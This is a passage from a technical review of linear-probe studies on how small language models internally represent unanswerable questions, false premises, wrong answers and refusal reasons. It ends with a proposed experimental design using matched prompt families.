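The wording of SelfAware's questions is a more basic problem. In Wagner's sample, word counts alone separated the answerable from the unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87. The questions models got right and the ones they got wrong come from the same sources, while the unanswerable ones come from others. A probe that responded only to wording would therefore group correct and wrong answers together, away from the unanswerable questions, which is the pattern Wagner found. Retraining without wrong answers doesn't rule out this explanation.

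A word-count classifier trained on the correct answers and unanswerable questions could test this. If it scored the wrong answers as close to the correct answers as the probe did, the L shape would be weak evidence of how the models represent answerability. Wagner did not report this comparison.

The correctness probes need a similar baseline, since some questions are visibly harder than others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared probes with predictions from features of the prompt, such as its words, subject area and expected difficulty. On 784 factual questions, probes on Qwen3-1.7B's activations predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points better than these features did, which was within the noise. Wagner's correctness probes could likewise be partly detecting question difficulty. But the gain was much larger in Llama 3.2 3B, so this explanation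 may not apply equally to all models.

Wagner ran two further tests that control better for wording. In the first, Gemma 2 2B answered ordinary factual questions about real countries and about countries with invented names. A probe trained on SelfAware separated the real-country questions from the invented-country ones with an AUROC of 0.76, and a probe trained on the country questions separated SelfAware's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.64. Some of the signal therefore goes beyond SelfAware's wording, because its unanswerable questions are largely philosophical and have almost no surface resemblance to questions about things such as an invented country's capital. However, a question about an invented country assumes that the country exists, so the test is as much about false premises as about answerability.

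The second test kept the form of the question fixed and changed only which real entity it asked about, for example comparing prominent countries with obscure ones, such as Comoros, whose capitals the model was unlikely to know. A detector built from sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B identified the obscure cases with AUROCs of 0.93 to 1.00 for capitals, languages and currencies, while output confidence scored 0.42 to 0.55. Probes in Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.80 for capitals and 0.87 for languages.

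The detector identifies facts the model probably lacks, which is closer to predicting a wrong answer than to recognising that no answer exists. Wagner presents these results as support for an internal answerability signal, but a question about the capital of Comoros does have an answer. The results show that activations can contain information missing from the output even when wording is controlled, but they don't help to separate answerability from correctness.

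The evidence suggests that answerability and correctness have largely separate signals, with some overlap. Wrong answers clearly differ from unanswerable questions in these models' activations, but it is uncertain how much of the difference comes from the wording of one dataset.

### From unanswerable questions to false premises

CREPE allows a better-controlled test because its sound questions and its questions with false premises come from the same Reddit forum. Wagner sampled 500 of each, limited them to 300 characters, and used half for testing. On these questions, word counts had an AUROC of only 0.59.

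| What the detector used | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.59 |
| Output confidence, trained probe | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| The model's reply when asked whether the premise is false | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Activations, logistic probe trained on CREPE | 0.69 to 0.73 |
| Activations, difference of means from CREPE | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| Activations, logistic probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65 to 0.70 |

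The activation probes did better than every other method, but far worse than they had on SelfAware. Wagner concludes that most of the near-perfect separation on SelfAware was specific to that dataset. The difference of means did better than logistic regression here, probably because a logistic probe with thousands of weights overfits on only a few hundred training examples.

The models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones. Asking them to estimate whether they could answer a question didn't help much either, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.66. The same request had worked well on SelfAware in Gemma (0.88) and Llama (0.81), but not in the Qwen models (0.59 to 0.66).

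The last row of the table reports the test for a shared direction. Without retraining, the probe for unanswerable questions (from SelfAware) detected false premises (from CREPE) with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.70. Wagner takes this as evidence that the two datasets share one answerability direction, and notes that the directions found by Lavi and colleagues also transferred to CREPE. But the difference-of-means probe trained on CREPE did better in every model, so the SelfAware probe captured only part of the available signal.

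Surprisingly, the answerability probes detected false premises hardly better than they detected wrong answers. The next table shows both tests for the three larger models. The first comparison uses the probe trained without wrong answers. The dedicated premise probe is the difference of means from CREPE, and the cosines are estimated from the ratio introduced earlier.

| Model | Transfer to wrong answers | Dedicated correctness probe | Estimated cosine | Transfer to false premises | Dedicated premise probe | Estimated cosine |
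|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The estimated overlap is larger for false premises, but mostly because the dedicated premise probes are weaker. If more training data produced a better premise probe, the estimated cosine would fall. For example, if the dedicated probe had an AUROC of 0.88, Llama's estimate would drop from 0.68 to 0.37. The difference between the two overlaps is therefore much less certain than the terms "one shared direction" and "two axes" suggest.

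Differences in wording could also hide some of the overlap. Kamiński and colleagues tested SelfAware probes on mathematics problems with missing information and got AUROCs near chance (0.46 to 0.57). When they removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict, the scores rose in all six models, to 0.53 to 0.80. If SelfAware's wording interferes with transfer to CREPE in the same way, the figures of 0.65 to 0.70 may understate how much the conditions share.

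Kamiński and colleagues also compared the angles between directions for different kinds of unanswerable question. In every model, the direction for questions nobody can answer was further from the directions for questions with missing information than those directions were from each other. After they rescaled the activations to account for noise, this was no longer true in any model. They conclude that it is unresolved whether these kinds of question have separate directions. Wagner's result for SelfAware might therefore not hold for questions whose answers are missing from a passage.

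Answerability and premise validity are best described as partly shared. Transfer between them is consistent across five models and persists when the style of the questions changes greatly, but it is too weak for an answerability probe to detect false premises reliably.

### False premises and wrong answers

None of the studies discussed here tests whether a probe for false premises also detects wrong answers. Wagner could not test this with CREPE because people on the forum answer in paragraphs, which can't be matched against a short list of correct answers.

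The other two comparisons don't settle the matter. If the answerability direction has a cosine of $a$ with the premise direction and $b$ with the correctness direction, the cosine between the last two can lie anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$, the range is −0.39 to 0.99, so the premise and correctness directions could be almost identical or partly opposed.

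Output confidence gives weak evidence that these conditions differ. In most models it predicted wrong answers on SelfAware fairly well, but it hardly detected false premises on CREPE. If a false premise affected a model in the same way as missing information, we would expect confidence to fall in both cases. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so this evidence is far from conclusive.

The closest direct test concerns a related problem, conflicts between a passage in the prompt and what a model learned in training. Such a conflict resembles a false premise in that the prompt contains a claim at odds with the model's knowledge. In *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025) tested whether hallucinations leave the same trace in a model as these conflicts.

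Transfer was tested in both directions. In Falcon-7B, detectors trained to predict hallucinated answers to TriviaQA questions were tested on NQ-Swap, in which each question appears once with a passage that supports the model's knowledge and once with a passage that contradicts it. A detector that used the model's output scores had an AUROC of 0.655 for hallucinations and 0.517 for conflicts. Detectors that used activations also stayed close to chance on conflicts, with occasional peaks of about 0.55.

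The reverse test used logistic probes trained on conflicts in LLaMA-3-8B. These probes were about 80% accurate on conflicts in the middle layers, but their AUROC for detecting hallucinated answers was near 0.5. Their accuracy at detecting hallucinated answers reached about 65% in a few layers, but this is hard to interpret because one of the three test datasets contained only hallucinated answers, so a probe could do well on it by flagging everything.

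Laraspata and colleagues conclude that the two phenomena are not strongly aligned. The experiment supports this only weakly:

- The detectors for hallucinations in Falcon-7B were poor even on their own task, and may have learned too little about hallucinations to show any transfer.
- Each direction of transfer used a different model, so one result can't confirm the other.
- In the LLaMA-3-8B test, other models had written the hallucinated answers, and the researchers put them into the prompt. The probe was therefore judging text it was given, not LLaMA's own answers.

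A stronger test would use one model for both directions, with that model's own answers and a good dedicated probe for each condition. Until someone runs this test, the relationship between premise validity and correctness remains unknown.

### Different reasons to refuse

Two other studies compare conditions that lead a model to refuse. Neither includes wrong answers, but both show how the choice of examples affects the apparent overlap between the conditions.

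Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals for safety reasons. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one asks about something that doesn't exist or can't be verified, one makes a comparable request about a real but sensitive target, and the other two are harmless versions that a model should answer. They computed a direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting the activations for the harmless version.

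In six models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Probes trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but those trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy.

Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals carry more of the shared signal. A simpler explanation for part of the asymmetry is that knowledge refusals were easier to detect in the first place. Dedicated probes were about 96% accurate on knowledge refusals and 84% on safety refusals. With a cosine of 0.75, the geometric model predicts transfer accuracies of 91% on knowledge refusals and 77% on safety refusals. The observed accuracies are lower, especially for safety refusals. Poorly placed thresholds could account for some of the remaining gap, because the study measured transfer by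 accuracy.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* found much less overlap. It used 64 matched pairs for each of three reasons to abstain, mainly in Qwen3-4B. The cosine was 0.16 between ambiguous questions and questions about fictional entities, 0.19 between fictional entities and harmful requests, and 0.09 between ambiguous questions and harmful requests. A question about who wrote a nonexistent novel presupposes that the novel exists, so the 0.16 figure is roughly a comparison between a kind of answerability and a kind of false premise.

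Changing one direction could nevertheless affect the behaviour associated with another. When the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model stopped expressing doubt about a film character who didn't exist and invented an actress who had played her. Changing the direction for ambiguous questions affected whether the model abstained on questions about fictional entities, but not on harmful requests.

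The difference between cosines of 0.7 and 0.2 may come from how the two papers selected their examples. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models refused both problematic prompts and answered both harmless ones. Their directions therefore include the model's preparation to refuse, regardless of the reason. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* did not require the model to abstain, so its directions may reflect the reasons for abstaining more than the response itself, compared with Son and colleagues' directions. It also compared directions from different layers, which tends to lower the cosine.

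If researchers train a probe only on questions that the model declines, unanswerable questions and false premises may seem to have more in common than they do. Most of the false-premise questions in Wagner's data were not ones the model declined, because Llama and Qwen2.5-7B never explicitly challenged a false premise under an ordinary prompt.

### Prompting a model to check the premise

A moderately accurate premise probe can still be useful when the model's own judgement is worse. Wagner got the same outcome in a second model with the experiment described earlier, which used a probe to decide when to ask the model to challenge a question. Wagner fixed the hypotheses and design before running it. The table gives the share of questions each model challenged, out of 120 with false premises and 120 with sound ones.

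| When the prompt asked for a challenge | Llama, false premises | Llama, sound questions | Qwen2.5-7B, false premises | Qwen2.5-7B, sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| The 35% selected by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

When Qwen was always prompted, it challenged sound questions slightly more often than false premises. When the probe selected which questions to prompt it on, it challenged false premises more than twice as often as sound questions. Wagner says the probe roughly tripled the precision of Llama's challenges (the share that were justified), but the rates in the table imply a smaller improvement, from 56% to 75%.

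A model can be right to challenge a premise and still give a wrong correction. Wagner compared Llama's challenges with CREPE's annotated corrections, using a language model trained to judge whether one text supports another. Only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises passed this check. Some of the rest were confident errors, and others were probably correct but worded differently from the annotation.

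Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found the same problem more widely when they tested methods for handling false premises on four datasets, including CREPE, with models up to Gemini 3 Flash. Methods that caught more false premises generally also rejected more sound ones. To find the cause, they gave the models the correct list of presuppositions and asked them only to check each one. Without any reference documents, Gemini 3 Flash correctly judged 93% of the false presuppositions about cancer but only 33% of the true ones. The models could not reliably tell which claims were true, so they tended to reject those they couldn't confirm.

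Wang and colleagues also labelled 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and found that about 13% had a false premise, compared with 50% in Wagner's experiment. If Llama still challenged each kind of question at the same rate, only 16% of the questions it challenged would have a false premise when it was always prompted, and 31% with the probe.

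## Naming the condition with multi-class probes and separate thresholds

Wagner's experiment with CREPE used a probe to select which questions would get a prompt telling the model to challenge the premise. A system that also handles unanswerable questions and false answers needs a probe that identifies which condition is present, because a pooled score can't distinguish between them.

### Multi-class and multi-label outputs

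A linear probe with several outputs computes a score $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$ for each category $k$. A multi-class probe converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using the softmax function. A multi-label probe converts each score separately:

$$p_k^{\text{multi-class}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad p_k^{\text{multi-label}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}}$$

The difference matters when a question with a false premise gets a false answer. Suppose the scores are 3 for "false premise" and "false answer", and −3 for "unanswerable" and "no problem". The multi-class probe gives each condition that is present a probability of just under 0.50, so neither reaches a threshold of 0.5. The multi-label probe gives each 0.95.

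A multi-class probe also needs the "no problem" category. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so without that category the probe would divide a probability of 1 among the three conditions even when the question is sound and the answer is correct. Each combination of conditions could instead be its own category, but three conditions have eight combinations, and the probe would need training examples of each.

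Training a multi-label linear probe amounts to training a separate probe for each condition, because the outputs share no weights. The multi-label probe's success is therefore no evidence that the conditions share a direction.

Accuracy figures for these probes mean little without a chance level for comparison. With $K$ equally common categories, random guessing has an expected accuracy of $1/K$. When one category is more common than the others, always choosing it gives an accuracy above $1/K$, so researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each category.

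### True, false and neither

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) trained a multi-class probe to sort statements into true, false and neither. They tested it on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The "neither" statements are about things with invented names, which a model can't have learned about.

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
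|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

Their method, sAwMIL, looks for the signal at every token instead of assuming that it is at the last one. It trains a separate linear classifier for each category in three stages:

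1. It trains a classifier on whole statements, treating each as a set of tokens of which only a few carry the signal.
2. It keeps the highest-scoring tokens from the part of the statement that settles whether it is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
3. It trains an ordinary linear classifier to separate those tokens from all the others.

Softmax then combines the three scores. The researchers also used conformal prediction, which can return more than one label for a statement. A result of "true or false" means the probe can't rule out either label, so the probe is still not multi-label.

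The sAwMIL paper compares its method with probes trained only on true and false statements. These probes labelled a statement "neither" unless its score was clearly typical of exactly one of the two classes. An early version of the paper gives the results for one model, the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, on word definitions.

| Method | True statements identified | False statements identified | "Neither" statements identified |
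|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 55% | 89% | 62% |
| Difference of means, true and false only | 81% | 85% | 7% |
| sAwMIL | 86% | 86% | 98% |

The difference-of-means probe classified 62% of the "neither" statements as false and 31% as true, so we can't rely on a truth probe to set aside claims the model has no information about. Most of sAwMIL's advantage on these statements probably comes from having "neither" examples in its training data. A simpler three-way classifier that used only the last token did about as well as sAwMIL on the dataset it was trained on, but transferred less well to the other datasets.

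Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and concluded that models don't represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites. But adding a third category would produce this result anyway. If the average activations for the three categories are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. A difference-of-means probe for "true" then points from the centre of the triangle towards one corner and a probe for "false" points towards another, so their cosine is −0.5 rather than −1.

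The invented names are a more serious limitation, because a probe could identify "neither" by detecting unfamiliar words. They are also an unusually easy case. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented countries, the model's confidence in its answers separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90, but it was at chance on CREPE's false premises.

The "neither" class may also cover more than one category. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats statements about invented things separately from statements about fictional ones. It relabels one kind as true, retrains the probe and measures how much the probe's other classifications change. As its title indicates, it links their stability to familiarity. A probe could therefore respond quite differently to an unanswerable question about a familiar subject than to a statement about the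 invented Staakess.

Wagner's test uses obscure countries such as Comoros instead of invented names. Each group of items also contained a true claim and a false claim about a better-known country. In Gemma 2 2B, the sparse-autoencoder detector sorted claims about capitals and languages into true, false and unknown. It made an error in one of the 51 groups for which it gave an answer. However, Wagner chose these two subjects after the detector had proved unreliable at judging truth for currencies.

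### Three kinds of medical failure

Naming is harder when the categories are different reasons for the same outcome. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied wrong answers to medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each wrote ten solutions to about 10,000 questions, and Liu divided the wrong ones into three kinds:

- a knowledge deficit, where the model gets a fact wrong
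- a break in reasoning, where the facts are right but the logic fails
- overthinking, where the model usually answers the question correctly but goes wrong in this particular long solution

Liu trained a three-way probe on the last token of 2,000 solutions of each kind.

| Model | Three-way accuracy | Accuracy with shuffled labels | Average cosine between the three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 34.6% | 0.82 |
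| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9% | 34.0% | 0.34 |

The activations contain some information about the kind of failure, but the probe identified the wrong kind about half the time. Detecting a failure was easier. In Llama, probes that separated correct solutions from one kind of failure were 76% to 82% accurate.

Llama's figures fit the geometric model from the earlier sections. If each failure shifts the activation far enough for a probe to reach 76% to 82% accuracy, and the shifts have a cosine similarity of 0.82, the best three-way probe would be about 51% to 57% accurate, because the shifts differ too little to separate the failures well.

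Qwen's directions were much less alike, which should have made the kinds easier to distinguish, but its three-way probe did worse. The shifts may be smaller in Qwen, or the noise may be concentrated in the directions that separate the kinds. Either way, we can't tell from the cosine between directions how well a probe can name a condition unless we also know how strong the signals are.

The labels limit what any probe could achieve. Two clinical students agreed only moderately on the three-way labels, with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They mostly disagreed about whether an error was one of knowledge or of reasoning. They agreed on overthinking 94% of the time, but a probe for overthinking alone was 71.6% accurate, when always answering "not overthinking" would be 66.7% accurate. The probe caught only 34% of the overthinking cases, and its balanced accuracy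 was 62%, where chance is 50%.

Naming the failure didn't help Liu correct it by steering. None of 29 ways of adding directions to Llama's activations reliably improved its answers. A system would probably have to use the name to choose another remedy, such as looking up a fact or generating a new solution.

### Conflicts between sources of knowledge

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, report much better results for models that take both images and text. They studied three kinds of conflict: between an image and the text in the prompt, between an image and what the model learned in training, and between the text and what the model learned. The third kind resembles a false premise.

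Three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters each wrote about 2,500 long responses to these inputs, with 640 to 1,026 per category. GPT-5 marked the passages in which a conflict affected the reasoning, and a four-way softmax probe classified each token as showing one of the conflicts or none. When the researchers took the highest score in each marked passage, a linear probe separated each category from the rest with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99.

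Their results for individual tokens separate detection from naming. The probe recognised 89% of the tokens without a conflict but missed 47% of those with one. When it did detect a conflict, it usually named the right kind:

| Conflict | Named correctly, among detected tokens |
|---|---|
| Text and learned knowledge | 99.4% |
| Image and text | 94.8% |
| Image and learned knowledge | 80.7% |

This is the opposite of Liu's pattern, and the way the dataset was built may explain why. Each kind of conflict had its own source and prompt format. Conflicts between text and learned knowledge came from TruthfulQA, with a list of wrong answers added to the question. Conflicts between images and text used ordinary photographs with long misleading descriptions. Conflicts between images and learned knowledge used AI-generated pictures of impossible scenes, such as a boat sailing on desert sand, and a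 prompt that required four steps of reasoning.

A probe could therefore name the conflict by recognising the kind of prompt. It couldn't use this shortcut to detect whether a conflict was active at a given token, because tokens with and without conflicts came from the same responses, and it did worse on that task. Tang and colleagues point out that the results hold across three models, but all three received the same kinds of prompt. A fairer test would create every kind of conflict from the same images and questions, with the same prompt format.

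The dataset's annotators disagreed most often when a model had both misread the image and followed the misleading text. They resolved these cases by labelling only the dominant conflict, so the probe had no examples labelled with both. Multi-label training would have kept both labels.

### Contradictions and paradoxes

A model may detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements based on 17 philosophical examples, each with four versions and a similar but coherent control. Besides the 17 controls, there were 24 contradictions, 32 paradoxes and 12 underdetermined cases, such as whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced.

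Lee asked the model to name the category, and it was right 55.3% of the time. Guessing at random among the four categories would give 25%, and answering "paradox" every time would give 38%. The model overused that answer, choosing it for 58 of the 85 statements. It recognised 31 of the 32 paradoxes, but it also gave that answer for half the contradictions, 7 of the 12 underdetermined cases and 8 of the 17 coherent controls.

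A linear probe at layer 18 separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79. The model's own answers, reduced to the same two categories, scored 0.67, and classifiers that used only the length or wording of the statements scored between 0.49 and 0.54. Lee kept all five versions of each example together when dividing the data, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising the example.

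Lee didn't train a four-way probe, so the probe's result covers only detection. The model named the categories poorly, but its activations may still distinguish them, since probes often find information that a model's replies don't reflect. This dataset could hardly have tested that, because it has only three underlying examples of underdetermined cases. Every coherent statement was also a control, so the probe may have learned some feature of how Lee wrote the controls.

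These figures come from the first version of the paper, which Lee has since retitled *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language*. That version doesn't compare false statements with impossible ones, so it can't support the claim in the new title.

### One combined score or two thresholds

Many systems need only decide whether to give or withhold an answer. Wagner tested whether separate scores help with this decision, using the correct answers, wrong answers and unanswerable questions from SelfAware. The aim was to keep as many correct answers as possible while answering at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and giving at most 50% of the wrong answers.

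Wagner compared four policies:

- a threshold on the model's confidence in its answer
- a threshold on an answerability score
- a threshold on a combined score, which a logistic classifier learned from the other two
- two thresholds, where the system answers only if both confidence and answerability are high enough

Neither score is enough by itself, because wrong answers resemble unanswerable questions in confidence and correct answers in answerability.

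Wagner chose the thresholds on one part of the data, checked the limits on a second part, and used a third part to measure the share of correct answers kept. The check used an upper bound on each error rate so that both limits would hold with 90% confidence. For example, if a policy answers none of 41 unanswerable questions, the upper bound $p$ satisfies $(1-p)^{41} = 0.05$, so $p$ is about 7%.

The table gives the share of correct answers each policy kept, and whether it met both limits.

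| Model | Correct answers tested | Confidence only | Answerability only | Combined score | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8 | 0.12, met | 0.50, missed | 0.88, met | 0.62, missed |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 0.38, missed | 0.12, missed | 0.75, missed | 0.75, missed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 0.27, met | 0.55, met | 0.73, missed | 1.00, missed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 0.31, met | 0.44, met | 0.81, met | 0.75, met |
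| Qwen2.5-14B | 17 | 0.41, missed | 0.35, met | 0.47, missed | 0.47, met |

In Llama, both policies that used two scores kept more than twice as many correct answers as confidence alone. The combined score kept only one more correct answer than the two thresholds, 13 out of 16 against 12. The two thresholds' rate of 0.75 is itself very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.93.

Wagner writes that at 14 billion parameters only the two-threshold policy met both limits. The paper's detailed results show that the answerability threshold also met them, though it kept 6 of the 17 correct answers while the two-threshold policy kept 8. Across the five models, each single-score policy met the limits three times, and each policy that used both scores met them twice. The argument for using two scores is that they can keep more correct answers, but the evidence for this comes from very few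 examples.

Small samples also affect whether a policy passes. Every policy failed in Qwen2.5-3B because each answered one of the 28 unanswerable questions used for the check, which put the upper bound on its error rate at 16%. To meet a stricter limit of 5% with 95% confidence, a policy would have to reject at least 59 unanswerable questions without a mistake.

Wagner repeated the whole procedure for the two-threshold policy on 100 random divisions of the data for four of the models. The policy met the limits in 68 divisions for Llama but in only 18 to 32 for the other three models. Llama kept an average of 59% of its correct answers, so the 75% in the table came from a fairly favourable division. Policies that passed the check rarely broke either limit on the test data, so the procedure was cautious, but it often failed to find a usable policy. Wagner didn't repeat the procedure for the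 other policies, so the results don't show whether two thresholds reliably beat a combined score.

Wagner's main argument for two thresholds is that a combined score can't support a separate guarantee for each kind of error. But Wagner also calculates both upper bounds for the combined score, and in Llama they match those for the two thresholds, at 7% for unanswerable questions and 38% for wrong answers. Anyone with labelled examples of both errors can measure both rates under any policy.

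However, raising the combined score's single threshold makes the system stricter about both kinds of error. With two thresholds, an operator can be stricter about unanswerable questions without changing the confidence threshold. The operator can also see which test an input failed, though low confidence is consistent with either kind of error.

False premises are harder to control because the probe for them is weaker. Wagner limited models to answering at most 15% of CREPE's false-premise questions. In the four models that met this limit, the policy allowed answers to only 9% to 25% of the sound questions. A system that used this test would withhold most of its good answers, unless it responded to flagged questions with something less drastic than a refusal.

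### When the system needs a name

A combined score is enough if the system responds to every detected problem in the same way, such as by declining to answer or passing the question to a person. It needs only one threshold and can use every signal at once. Separate outputs are useful when the system would respond differently to each condition, or when its operator wants to adjust each condition's error limits independently.

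Even then, acting on the name is worthwhile only if the name is reliable enough. Suppose that a correct challenge to a false premise gains one unit, an unjustified challenge costs $c$ units, and doing nothing gains zero. If the probability that the premise really is false is $p$, a challenge pays on average when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If an unjustified challenge does as much harm as a justified one does good, $p$ has to exceed 0.5. If it does three times as much harm, $p$ has to exceed 0.75. By the previous section's estimate, about 31% of Llama's probe-guided challenges would be justified at the rate of false premises found in real chatbot conversations. Those challenges would do more good than harm overall only if an unjustified one did less than about 45% as much harm as a justified one did good.

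Other responses, such as searching, are less risky when the probe names the wrong condition. A search can supply a missing fact, and it may also turn up evidence that the premise is false or the answer is wrong. A system could therefore search whenever a combined score is high, and challenge the premise only when a separate output gives strong evidence that it is false. A search won't help with questions that have no determinate answer, like many in SelfAware. A system that handles these questions needs an output that distinguishes them from questions whose answers are missing from the passage.

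## An experiment that would decide the question

Nobody appears to have trained one probe on unanswerable questions, false premises and false answers, and reported how well it detects each. Wagner trained separate probes for the three conditions. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on pooled data, but only from different kinds of unanswerable question.

Such a study could use existing methods but would need new data. In the comparisons so far, each condition usually comes from its own dataset, so the topic, format and wording change along with the condition. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* shows that this can affect the results. For each of three reasons to abstain, it computed directions from matched pairs of prompts and from separately collected datasets. For all three reasons, steering with the matched-pair directions changed how often Qwen3-4B abstained more than steering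 with the other directions did. The test prompts were built like the matched pairs, which probably favoured the matched-pair directions.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) comes close to providing the data this study needs. It asked models three kinds of question about one invented text: some about a stated fact, some that contained a false claim, and some about a fact the text never gave. However, it measured only the models' replies, not their activations.

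### One family of prompts

A family is a set of eight prompts, each with a passage, a question and a draft claim. Here is the version with nothing wrong:

- Passage: "The Velmar Treaty banned the hunting of gray seals. Delegates signed it in Bergen. The Heron Act became law in 1940."
- Question: "In which town did delegates sign the Velmar Treaty, which made it illegal to hunt gray seals?"
- Draft claim: "The Heron Act became law before 1943."

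The question and the claim stay the same in all eight prompts. Three words in the passage change, and each change creates one condition.

| Conditions present | The treaty … hunting | Delegates signed it in … | The act became law in … |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | banned | Bergen | 1940 |
| Missing answer | banned | April | 1940 |
| False premise | allowed | Bergen | 1940 |
| False claim | banned | Bergen | 1946 |
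| Missing answer, false premise | allowed | April | 1940 |
| Missing answer, false claim | banned | April | 1946 |
| False premise, false claim | allowed | Bergen | 1946 |
| All three | allowed | April | 1946 |

The combined cells matter because real questions can have several problems at once. *AbstentionBench* (2025) groups existing datasets by the reason a model should abstain, such as a false premise or a context that lacks a key detail, and acknowledges that these categories overlap.

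A probe could still learn that the word "allowed" signals a false premise. To prevent this, the researchers reverse the question in a random half of the families, so that it describes the treaty as making the hunt legal and "banned" creates the false premise. They likewise ask for the month instead of the town in half the families, and change "before 1943" to "after 1943" in half, so that no single word predicts a condition. The question and claim also avoid the words that change in the passage, so a probe can't succeed by counting repeated words.

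The names are invented because a passage that contradicted real history would also conflict with what the model learned in training.

Every prompt gives the question and the claim, then ends with the same closing words. Every probe reads the activation at the last token, which can reflect all three conditions because it comes after both the question and the claim. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, also put candidate answers in the prompt and read the activations in a single pass.

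The draft claim is about a different fact from the question. If it answered the question, it would be unsupported whenever the passage lacked the answer, so the researchers couldn't vary the two conditions independently.

This choice has a limitation, because the claim tests whether a statement is true, not whether the model's own answer is right. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted a wrong intermediate result into prompts with multi-step arithmetic problems. Probes detected the wrong result with AUROCs above 0.98, but were near chance at predicting whether it would make the model's final answer wrong.

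The study therefore needs a second dataset for answer correctness. The researchers ask each model trivia questions, replace the draft claim with the model's own answers, and collect at least 500 right and 500 wrong answers for testing. They can then check whether the probes from the matched families also work on the model's own mistakes.

In the families, false premises and false claims both contradict the passage, so a probe might transfer between them by detecting that contradiction. A third dataset tests this with prompts that have no passage and rely on facts the model has previously stated correctly. For example, "Which river runs through Rome, the capital of France?" has a false premise. If transfer between false premises and false claims disappears in these prompts, the shared signal was probably a conflict with the passage.

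### Keeping families together

All eight prompts in a family must go into the same split, either training or testing. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes on pairs of prompts, one with a conflict between the context and the model's knowledge and one without. At one layer, held-out accuracy was 24% when the split separated some pairs and 56% when it kept them together. Each separated test prompt had a near-copy in the training data with the opposite label, which pushed the probe towards the wrong answer.

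The same effect may explain why the word-count classifier of Kamiński and colleagues scored far below chance, with an AUROC of 0.24, on pairs of mathematics problems that differed by a small edit.

Families built from the same sentence template should also go in the same split, so that no template appears in both training and test data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) splits its prompts about professions and personal traits this way.

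The instructions around each family also need to vary. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Directions from the same wording but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different wordings averaged 0.37. Adding more wordings can fix this dependence on the prompt, which adding more items can't.

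The problem should be smaller here, because wording distinguished the two classes in Noël's study. But Poulis and colleagues found that changing only the surrounding prompt produced nearly orthogonal truth directions. The researchers should therefore combine every family with eight sets of instructions, train the probe on six sets and test it on the other two.

With 1,500 families, they could use 800 for training, 200 for choosing layers and thresholds, and 500 for testing.

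### The tests in order

1. Train a dedicated probe for each condition. If a dedicated probe does little better than chance, the later tests say little about that condition.
2. Test each dedicated probe on the other two conditions. This gives six transfer scores, and the ratio introduced earlier converts each one to an estimated cosine.
3. Train on two conditions and test on the third. The researchers must choose the layer without using the third condition.
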